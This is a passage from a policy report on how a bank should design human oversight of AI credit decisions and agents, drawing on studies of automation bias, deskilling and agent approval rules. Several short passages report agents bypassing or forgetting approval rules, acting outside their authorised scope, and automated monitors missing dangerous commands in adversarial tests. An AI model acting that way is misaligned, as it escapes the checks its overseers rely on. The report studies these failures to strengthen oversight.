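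The researchers think that physicians mistook relevant text for proof, though a text can concern the right disease without establishing the diagnosis. Similarly, a payslip can prove that the applicant's income fell without showing that she will fail to repay. Linking the payslip to the words "elevated repayment risk" on the screen may lead the officer to treat the risk as documented too.

Chanda and colleagues suggest testing designs that warn users when the search for evidence was weak, distinguish a source that proves the answer from one that only covers the same subject, and require an explicit check before anyone changes an answer. The bank could adapt the second idea by linking documents only to factual statements and labelling everything else as the system's inference.

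The screen should also list what the system didn't have. Gaube and colleagues include signs of a mismatch between training and actual use among the cues an overseer may need. In the parental leave case, a line such as "The system has no information on why income changed" would point the officer to the gap. Adding this takes very little effort, but officers will soon stop noticing a standard list that appears on every file. The screen should show only the gaps that could affect the applicant.

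### Explanations and confidence scores

Guidance often recommends explainable systems. An explanation shows the reviewer how the system reached its output, for instance by ranking the factors that affected a score, which should help her spot bad reasons. The results are mixed. Wilson and colleagues cite some research in which explanations reduced overreliance and some in which they were more valuable for difficult tasks.

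Examples of human review failing to catch AI errors are easier to find than examples of it working. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm. It also cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they had received an explanation of the algorithm and used it for several rounds.

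In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues put plus and minus signs beside each applicant's characteristics, including gender and nationality. Participants using the generic AI could see that it was marking women down, but its preferences still influenced them.

Explanations probably help reviewers most when checking them is quicker than redoing the work. For example, a loan officer can check "Monthly debt payments are 52% of income; the limit is 45%" against two documents. She can't do much to check "risk profile: elevated", even if it comes with coloured bars.

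Xu and colleagues found that a system's confidence scores can be a poor guide to its errors. A high score on a wrong answer also gives the officer another reason to accept it. A second opinion from other models may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. The physicians could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

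The control group saw only the advice. The treatment group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the average of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most encouraging result for a change to the screen, because it comes from a randomised comparison with a recent model. The benefit could be small, though, and the trial didn't test the benchmark figure and the traffic light separately. Half the cases also contained errors, a far higher share than the bank would see. With real loan files, most red lights could be false alarms, and officers would start ignoring them. The bank would also have to monitor green lights, because if three models share a mistake, the officer sees them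 agree and may drop her own objection, as the physicians did when a citation seemed to back the AI.

### Written reasons, workload limits and a second reader

Requiring a written reason slows the officer down and leaves a record for others to examine. The bank should ask for an equally short reason whether she accepts or overrides the recommendation.

Even then, writing a reason can become as empty an exercise as keeping logs was for Bainbridge's operators, since an officer can paste "income insufficient" into ninety files. It is better to ask the officer for one fact from the applicant's documents that supports the decision and doesn't appear in the AI's summary, so that she has to open the file. The bank should not let the AI draft the reason, because she would then be approving two AI outputs.

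Limiting workload directly addresses the shortage of time. To set a limit, the bank can time experienced officers while they properly review a varied set of files, including difficult ones. If a review takes twelve minutes on average, an officer can do five an hour, and ninety would take her 18 hours. The limit should apply to the daily average, so that she can spend half an hour on a hard case and two minutes on an obvious one.

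Enough time doesn't guarantee a good review. The physicians in the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and those given flawed advice still scored much lower than the others. A limit also costs money, so it is the first protection to be dropped when applications pile up. The bank needs to decide in advance how it will respond, for example by telling applicants that decisions will take longer.

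A second officer can help if they make different mistakes from the first. Suppose two officers each catch 80% of errors independently, each wrongly overturns 2% of correct decisions, and either can change the outcome. For the 1,000 flagged cases, of which 240 are wrong, the second officer reduces the number of wrong decisions from about 63 to 40. This takes another 200 hours, or roughly eight and a half hours for each wrong decision avoided.

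If both officers see the same misleading summary, they may miss the same errors. The second officer may also make things worse by overturning correct decisions. They should therefore record their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation or the first officer's decision.

A second reader can also make the first less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring case, they found a risk that responsibility would be spread across two designated overseers, each of whom might rely on the other. At the bank, each officer could assume that the other had read the payslips. Having a second officer read only a sample of files, without telling the first which ones, would reduce both this risk and the cost. The sample should include approvals of the AI's recommendation as well as overrides. If only overrides are reviewed, officers will see the review as a penalty for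 disagreeing with the AI.

### One review screen, before and after

The bank's old screen shows the officer "REFUSE" in red above a score of 38 out of 100, followed by the paragraph about repayment risk. The applicant's documents are in another program. A large button confirms the refusal, and a smaller one opens the override form. A counter shows how many of the day's ninety files remain.

The new screen first shows the applicant's documents without a recommendation. The officer sees that monthly income fell in February and recovered in November, and that the employer's letter mentions parental leave. She records "grant" as her provisional decision. The system shows its score only after she has done this, and the score still favours refusal.

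| Part of the review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First thing shown | The AI's recommendation | The application and supporting documents |
| Officer's own view | Never recorded | Recorded before the recommendation appears |
| AI's rationale | One fluent paragraph | Facts linked to documents, with inferences labelled |
| Missing information | Not shown | "No information on why income changed" |
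| Warning | The system's own score | A notice when a different model disagrees |
| Choices | Confirm, or fill in an override form | Grant, refuse or ask the applicant, with equal effort |
| Written reason | Only for overrides | One fact from the documents for every decision |
| Workload | Ninety files a day | About 35 a day, averaged over easy and hard files |
| Second reader | None | A random sample, read without the AI's or first officer's answer |

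The officer can now compare her reason with the system's. The payslips confirm that income fell, but the claim about repayment is labelled "inference". The notice about missing information shows why the system may have got it wrong. She keeps her decision and writes, "Back on full salary since November, after parental leave."

At 35 files a day, the 1,000 flagged refusals need about 29 officer-days a month, compared with 11 on the old screen. Researchers tested several of these features separately, mostly on physicians, and the combination could be slow or irritating even if no single feature was. The bank should therefore test both screens on old applications with known errors before replacing the old one. If the full version is too slow, the linked documents and the equal effort for either decision are the parts to keep, because the documents help an officer confirm a suspected mistake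 and equal effort removes a reason to let it pass.

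## Choosing and training reviewers, and keeping their skills

A better screen shows the loan officer the employer's letter and the payslips, but she still has to interpret them. Someone who has never assessed an application without a score may not realise that a dip in income during parental leave is a poor guide to next year's income. The bank needs reviewers who can make that judgement and who keep the skill once the system does most of the lending work.

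### What a reviewer has to know

A loan reviewer needs to know the usual patterns in incomes and debts, what each document proves, and where the bank's rules allow discretion. Experience helps, but even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues sometimes followed incorrect AI suggestions.

She also needs to know how this particular system fails. For example, the bank's system treats every fall in income alike and misreads scanned payslips from one payroll company. A general course on AI bias won't teach her this. The bank can learn about these faults from the provider's documentation and from the errors it finds in its own sampling. In an opinion piece for Business Today, a partner at the consultancy KPMG in India recommends training reviewers to search each output for a hidden error instead of confirming the obvious answer.

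Finally, she has to know when to pass a case on and to whom. The bank could write down a few triggers, such as a document she can't verify or the same mistake appearing three times in a week. Repeated mistakes matter because correcting them file by file leaves the fault in the system.

The KPMG partner suggests recruiting the first reviewers from experienced staff whose jobs AI is changing. At the bank, these are the officers who assessed applications before it adopted the system. Experienced officers aren't necessarily good at spotting errors, so the bank should also test candidates on old applications with known mistakes.

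### The AI literacy duty after the 2026 amendments

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act covers "AI literacy", meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The duty has applied since 2 February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus softened it with amendments that, according to the IAPP, entered into force on 27 July 2026.

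Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new wording of the AI literacy requirement. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the people who operate AI for them. Now they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. They must still consider what their staff already know, where the system will be used and whom it will affect.

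Recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated that it added a compliance burden, particularly for smaller ones. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) calls the result a binding "obligation of means", a compromise between the voluntary rule the Council wanted and Parliament's more prescriptive one. Under such an obligation, the bank has to make an effort but isn't responsible for the outcome. National market surveillance authorities enforce the article, according to the European Commission.

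On this wording, the bank could probably comply by giving each group of staff a course suited to its work, without checking whether anyone learned from it. Article 26 will be stricter for the officer who oversees the credit-scoring system, who must have the "necessary competence" from December 2027. The sentence about not guaranteeing a level of literacy refers only to Article 4, so the bank can't use it to excuse an incompetent reviewer.

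The passages on competence in California's rules, the ICO's draft and the New Zealand guidance describe the reviewer's task more closely, but none sets a number of hours or a pass mark. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply with Article 4. The EU already has a repository of literacy practices collected through surveys, which is described in an article on data.europa.eu, its data portal. The bank may find ideas in the repository, but an entry shows only that an organisation uses a practice.

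### Does training reduce over-reliance?

The studies of reviewers in the previous section give little support to the idea that training alone protects people from an AI's influence. All the physicians in the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues had been trained to evaluate AI output, but those given flawed advice still did worse than the others. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so training may still have reduced the damage. A warning about discrimination also failed to protect the participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment.

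The evidence is stronger for changing the review step than for training reviewers. In the later trial by Qazi and colleagues, accuracy figures and a traffic light helped physicians who had already had AI training. The bank therefore shouldn't use a course as a cheap substitute for a new screen or a lighter workload.

The bank can fairly easily estimate the effect of its own course by training a randomly chosen half of its officers first, then giving all of them the same old files with known errors and comparing the two groups' results. With a dozen officers, the estimate would be rough. The bank should also count the correct recommendations that officers reject, because a course that only makes people suspicious could add as many errors as it removes.

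### Can working with AI erode the skill to check it?

Automation bias affects a decision while the AI's answer is on the screen. Deskilling happens more slowly, as people get worse at doing the work themselves because a machine usually does it or helps them do it. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators, and there is now some evidence of it in medicine.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025). The AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The clinics used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed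 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI, or 22.4%. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

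This was an observational study, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. The clinics carried out more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI) than in the first (795), because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The fall was also largest in the clinics that started with the highest rates, where some decline towards the average was likely anyway. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

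Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the table's Norwegian and Polish percentages aren't directly comparable.

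| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI. When they stopped using it, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as at the start, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly gained any. The experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly in any phase. This trial wasn't randomised either, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest change in either direction.

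Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss could come from a habit of waiting for the AI's cue, which fades once the AI is permanently removed. That would reassure a hospital planning for a power cut, but it doesn't help the bank much, because its officers will work with the system every day.

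There is also some evidence that AI can speed up learning. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years of AI use, and doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster than before. Weaker doctors showed no significant change. Three years is long enough for people to improve through ordinary practice, so AI may not have caused the improvement.

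Random assignment can separate the two, and researchers have begun to use it with learners, for example in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic study of programmers by Shen and Tamkin. The effect may depend on which parts of the thinking the person leaves to the AI. A trainee who assesses a loan file and then compares her answer with the system's is doing different work from one who edits the system's assessment, even if both spend the same time on it.

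Some loss of skill may not matter. In a letter responding to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" for what happens when a tool reliably does part of a task and people practise that part less and attend to something else. They consider this unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the automation is absent or misleading. A loan officer can safely forget how to calculate a debt ratio by hand, but she still needs to know what a sudden change in that ratio might mean so that she can notice when the system is wrong.

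### Who will review in ten years?

New officers may never acquire the skill that experienced officers risk losing. In their white paper from the CIVIC-AI 2026 workshop, Wu and colleagues observe that the tasks easiest to hand to AI are frequent, follow a set procedure and are simple to check. Junior staff develop their judgement on these same tasks. At the bank, trainees used to spend a year or two on small, ordinary loans before handling difficult ones, but the system now decides those ordinary loans.

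Suppose all eight of the bank's reviewers learned to lend before the system arrived, and two of them leave and are replaced each year. After four years, no reviewer will have worked without the score, even though the oversight policy, override button and audit trail are unchanged.

The white paper's main objection to relying on sign-offs and audit trails is that the rules behind them assume capable reviewers but don't address whether the reorganised work will keep producing them. An arrangement can therefore meet every requirement at launch and later stop providing real oversight, without anyone breaking a rule. Wu and colleagues conclude that organisations have to treat human control as a matter of workforce planning as well as process design, and track its effects on skills and careers over several years.

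Their argument is persuasive, but there is little evidence for it so far. The Singaporean figures they cite show no collapse in entry-level work. Openings in professional, managerial and technical jobs rose slightly, from 32,500 in December 2025 to 32,800 in March 2026. But vacancy counts don't show what new staff get to do. Firms in Singapore reported redesigning roles (18.9%) more often than cutting headcount (6.2%), so junior jobs could survive but lose the tasks people learned from.

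New reviewers may also not need to learn the way their predecessors did. Much of the junior work was copying figures between forms, and a trainee who gets quick feedback on well-chosen files might learn faster than one who waited years to see which loans went bad. But the bank would have to organise that feedback, because trainees no longer get feedback by doing the old work.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

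| Remedy | What the bank would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Periods without AI | Have officers decide some ordinary applications with the system off | Indirect and mixed, from colonoscopy |
| Rotation | Move reviewers into lending or debt collection for part of the year | A proposal, without trial results |
| Case library | Let officers practise on old files with seeded errors | A proposal; the studies above planted errors to measure reviewers, not to train them |
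| Career path | Create senior reviewer posts that lead to jobs in risk or product design | A proposal, without trial results |

Working without AI for set periods is the most widely supported way to keep reviewers' skills. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, compares these periods to the hours pilots must fly without autopilot, and recommends that employers require them rather than leave them to each worker. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend practice without AI for doctors, and Singapore's framework for AI agents also advises organisations to preserve tradecraft.

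But the Polish doctors still performed almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and detection fell in those colonoscopies. If AI caused the fall, switching it off on some days didn't prevent it. Officers probably need more deliberate practice, with someone telling them afterwards what they missed. The redesigned screen provides part of this, since officers decide before they see the recommendation. However, they see only flagged refusals, and they also need ordinary files to remember what a normal application looks like.

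Rotation can supply some of that feedback. An officer who spends a month in debt collection finds out why borrowers stop paying, which she would rarely learn at the review desk. The bank would then have to brief her on the month of system changes she missed.

A case library becomes more useful as the AI improves. Wu and colleagues hold that reviewers need regular exposure to AI failure to keep their checking skills current. An officer who reads 35 unselected files a day encounters between one and two errors if the system is wrong 4% of the time, but only about one every three days if it is wrong 1% of the time. Seeded errors can make up the difference, but they have to come from the current version of the system, or officers will learn to catch mistakes it no longer makes.

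A career path could help recruit capable people who don't currently want the job. The KPMG partner in Business Today notes that staff often see little career value in reviewing, and he proposes credentials and routes into governance and product work. But those routes could also draw the best reviewers away as soon as they become good at the work.

With the evidence this weak, the bank should start by having trainees decide a share of ordinary applications before they see the system's answer, with an experienced officer reviewing the results, because this also solves the succession problem. Wu and colleagues similarly propose that junior survey researchers code some answers themselves before an AI does. If a trainee takes half an hour per file, ten files a week would take five hours of her time and perhaps one of the officer's. The system could have decided those applications in seconds, so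 the bank has to reserve the hours in its staffing plan, or they will be cut the first time applications pile up.

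## Setting approval rules for AI agents

An AI agent can handle every step of a loan application, from querying the credit register to sending the offer, within a minute or two. The bank has to decide which of these steps must wait for a person's approval.

### Why approving every action doesn't work

Suppose the agent handles the bank's 10,000 applications a month and takes 15 actions on each. If officers spend ten seconds approving each action, they need about 417 hours a month. That is about twice the 200 hours they would need to read the 1,000 flagged cases properly, and ten seconds is too short to check an action carefully.

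Some actions can't be undone. A bank can reschedule a phone call, but it can't unsend an email that discloses one customer's debts to another.

An officer who approves every step may still miss a mistake. Suppose the agent misreads a payslip and records monthly pay of £2,300 instead of £3,200. Saving the figure looks routine, the affordability calculation is correct for that figure, and the refusal follows the bank's rules. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a similar example from supply chains, where one invented inventory figure leads to orders for far too much or too little stock at later steps.

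### Singapore's four levels of human involvement

Singapore launched the framework in January 2026. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework distinguishes four levels of human involvement.

| Level | When a person must approve | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | An officer approves each search, calculation and letter |
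| Agent and human collaborate | At significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment | An officer approves changes to customer records and can pause the agent or take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount | An officer approves only large loans and cases the agent can't complete |
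| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the actions later | The agent completes applications and an analyst checks some the next week |

At the first level, a person is in the loop for every action. At the two middle levels, a person is in the loop for some actions and, at best, on the loop (able to intervene in time) for the rest. At the last level, the analyst who checks applications a week later is not on the loop, because she can't intervene in time.

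IMDA acknowledges that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". It also warns that making people approve actions continuously can cause automation bias and alert fatigue, in which people start ignoring warnings because they see too many.

The bank can set different levels for different tasks the agent does. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, a trade-press article, describes an invoice agent that settles small discrepancies by itself and sends unusual ones to a person, while a process outside the agent's control verifies changes to a supplier's bank details. Labelling this agent "autonomous" or "human approved" would hide these differences.

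### Where the agent must stop

A checkpoint is a point in an agent's work at which it must stop until a person approves. IMDA recommends four kinds:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a high-risk field. The bank might include loan refusals.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making payments or sending communications.
- Atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work. A lending agent has no reason to read staff salaries.
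- User-defined limits, which let people add their own checkpoints to the organisation's. An officer might ask to see every offer above £5,000.

Read literally, the second category would require approval for every payslip reminder, because a reminder is a communication. The bank should therefore consider how much harm an action can do as well as whether it can be undone. Atypical behaviour is different because nobody can list it all in advance, so the bank needs software that can distinguish it from normal work. The effectiveness of this checkpoint depends on how well the software does that.

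IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and clear, show the risk, and avoid long logs or raw data. A simple yes or no is enough for access to a database, but it may be better to let a person reviewing an agent's plan edit it. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the reviewer to justify the decision in writing, whether they approve or reject the action.

An approval request can be too short to check. "Send refusal: income below threshold, confidence 94%" is clear, but the officer can't tell from it that the agent misread the payslip. The request should link to the payslip and show the figure the agent took from it.

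If nobody can be reached to approve an action, or the agent attempts something that no approval policy covers, IMDA recommends denying the action by default. This corresponds to step five on the scale used by Parasuraman and colleagues. Denial isn't always safe. If an agent needs approval to hold a suspicious payment and the approving officer is at lunch, denying the hold lets the payment go through. The bank has to work out what happens if the agent doesn't take each action, and name a second approver where waiting is harmful.

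Software outside the agent should enforce these rules. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" an approval rule that exists only in its written instructions. If the bank's email system blocks any refusal that an officer hasn't approved, the agent can't send one even if it ignores the rule.

### How Tencent sets permissions

The most detailed company case study on approvals in IMDA's framework covers CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent developed and its engineers use. CodeBuddy can plan, write, test and deploy code, and its default approval rules depend on the type of action.

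| Action | Default rule | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files and listing folders | Runs freely | No approval needed |
| Editing files | Needs approval | Until the session ends |
| Running shell commands, which can start programs or delete files | Needs approval | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Fetching data over the network | Needs approval | Not stated |
| Using an external tool | Rules allow it, deny it or make the agent ask; a newly connected tool server also needs a trust check | Depends on the rule |

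Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. They might relax them for an internal documentation site and tighten them where the agent can reach passwords or live systems. If a command looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can require a new approval even when the engineer has already allowed similar ones.

The duration column shows how much an approval covers. Once an engineer permanently approves a command, it normally runs again without anyone looking at it, so the engineer has set a rule rather than reviewed what the agent does next. It is odd that permanent approvals apply to shell commands, since these can edit files too. An engineer might have to renew permission for file edits every session, while a shell command approved months ago edits files without any new approval.

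CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, the agent proposes a command to back up a database and explains that the command will compress the copy, save it in a named folder and leave the original unchanged. This helps an engineer who can't read the command, but it doesn't prompt them to ask who else can open that folder, which could matter more if the database holds customer records.

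Tencent doesn't report how many bad commands its engineers stopped under these rules. The bank could still copy the limit on how long an approval lasts. An officer might allow the agent to email one applicant about missing documents until that application closes, but she should never be able to give it permanent approval to refuse applications.

### Do people read what they approve?

The best evidence on this comes from coding agents, and much of it from a company that sells one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used its agent Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%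 for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead watch and step in when needed. The interruptions show that users were watching, but not that they caught dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test code before releasing it. A loan officer can't test a refusal this way before issuing it.

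Later figures suggest that many users who still approved each action weren't reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts were probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate is unsurprising. To test whether people would notice a dangerous one, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

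Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. "Auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People blocked only six commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

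Anthropic was testing its own product and made auto mode the default for several plans a week after publishing. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. But these factors seem unlikely to fully explain a catch rate of 5% for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

Users did engage with larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. They may often have done so because they preferred another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often they caught mistakes. But it suggests that people pay more attention when a request concerns something they have an opinion about.

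### When output grows faster than review

Approval also becomes less thorough when people review an agent's finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the product. The average number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

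The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers approved more pull requests but did about the same amount of careful review. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month, while approving roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

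The reduction in human review didn't produce a visible fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers didn't make unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Some of the lost review may have been unnecessary, or the harm from losing it may take longer to appear. They recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and monitoring what people no longer read.

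Results from open-source projects are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people across 224 organisations reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. Among operators of fleets of agents, however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review, and that changes from developers with little ownership of the code received less scrutiny than those from core members.

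### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

In March 2026, several news outlets reported that Amazon had responded to outages on its shopping site by requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted code changes. The Fortune article *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) traces the claim to the Financial Times, which cited an email from Amazon senior vice president Dave Treadwell. The rule would have applied to changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

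Amazon told Fortune that these engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. In a public statement, it also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

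A broader measure is better supported. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* quotes him describing the measures as temporary and puts the number of systems affected at roughly 335. Both accounts could be true, because extra checks on critical systems needn't depend on whether an engineer used AI. The report of the sign-off rule remains unconfirmed, and the company disputes it.

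A rule requiring approval for AI-written code would have been weak, whether or not Amazon had one. By Amazon's account, a person made the change after reading bad advice, so the rule wouldn't have covered it. A rule based on the importance of the system would have, and nobody would need to work out how much of a change came from an AI. The bank should likewise require approval for refusals because of their effect on the applicant, regardless of whether an agent or a junior officer drafted them.

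### Fewer approvals, narrower permissions or automated monitoring

Organisations have three main ways to avoid asking people to approve everything. Each leaves a person with different decisions to make.

**Reserving approvals for consequential actions** gives people time to consider them. Dayos, an automation company described in IMDA's framework, scores each type of IT request on how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person can realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports savings from the system but no error rates.

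With this approach, an officer can still decide whether a particular applicant gets a loan, but she can't see the small steps that led to the proposal unless the request shows them. Approving a plan in advance gives her less influence than approving the result. If she approves "assess today's 50 applications under the standard policy", she hasn't considered any of the 50 people, and her approval probably wouldn't count as meaningful involvement in any resulting refusals under data protection law.

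**Narrower permissions** make some approvals unnecessary because the agent can no longer take the actions that would need them. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and never more access than the person it works for has. In another of its cases, a human resources director sets limits before each monthly payroll run, including which records the agent can use and the most it can transfer. Hardware then blocks anything outside those limits. Enforcing limits this way is better than relying on instructions, since AI laboratories reported in 2026 that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope.

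When people set an agent's limits in advance, they control what it can ever do, but they don't decide individual cases within those limits. A lending agent that can't delete records can still wrongly refuse an applicant. People also have to set the limits correctly. The Financial Times linked the AI coding tool Kiro to a December 2025 disruption of one of Amazon's cloud services. Amazon blamed a misconfigured access role, according to GeekWire.

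**Automated monitoring** checks every action and passes some to a person. When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, the agent finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user must approve actions manually again. Requests are rare enough that people may read them. But users can decide only on what the monitor passes on, and in the study it allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. When the AI safety startup Apollo Research tested the monitor with examples designed to fool it, the monitor missed 7% even after improvements. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

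| Response | What a person can decide | What no person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, weightier approvals | Whether a specific consequential action goes ahead | The smaller steps before it |
| Narrower permissions | What the agent can do at all | Individual cases within the limits |
| Automated monitoring | The cases the monitor passes on | Everything the monitor allows, including its mistakes |

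Unlike access limits and monitoring, an approval requirement reliably gives an officer a say in an individual applicant's case. The bank should therefore require approval for refusals and use access limits and monitoring to reduce how many other actions need it. The bank could start by giving the agent read-only access to the credit register, letting it open one applicant's file at a time, and blocking it from deleting records. The agent could send payslip reminders from a fixed template without approval. A monitor would stop it if it tried to open a file unrelated to the application or sent an unusual number of emails.

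An officer would review each flagged refusal on the redesigned screen. If no officer were available, the refusal would stay unsent. If the agent produced more cases than the officers could read, the bank would have to slow it down.

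## Assigning responsibility for AI-assisted decisions

When a loan officer approves a refusal that an AI agent drafted, the bank records her name. If the refusal turns out to be wrong, hers is the easiest name to find, even though she didn't choose the system, set its permissions or decide how many files she would get that day. The bank should therefore decide in advance who is responsible for each part of the work, and give those people the power to do it.

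### Five responsibilities in one workflow

Someone has to approve the use of the AI, set its limits, review its outputs, stop it if necessary and answer to the person affected by the decision. The law sometimes requires an organisation that deploys AI to assign people to oversee it, but mostly lets the organisation decide who does each of these tasks.

In its framework for AI agents, IMDA suggests dividing the work by team. Senior leaders define the permitted uses and the limits on data access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent, and cybersecurity teams set security rules and look for weaknesses. Users follow the policies, attend training and report faults.

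IMDA's case study of PwC Singapore applies this to a single tool. The firm's technology team, called the AI Factory, built three agents that draft the research and analysis sections of internal reports. A user chooses the sections, and the agents retrieve and combine source material and write a draft in seconds. PwC divides responsibility for the tool among four roles. The table sorts these roles by the five responsibilities and adds a possible equivalent at the bank.

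| Responsibility | PwC Singapore | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the use | The use case owner confirms a legitimate need and makes sure that oversight is in place | Head of lending |
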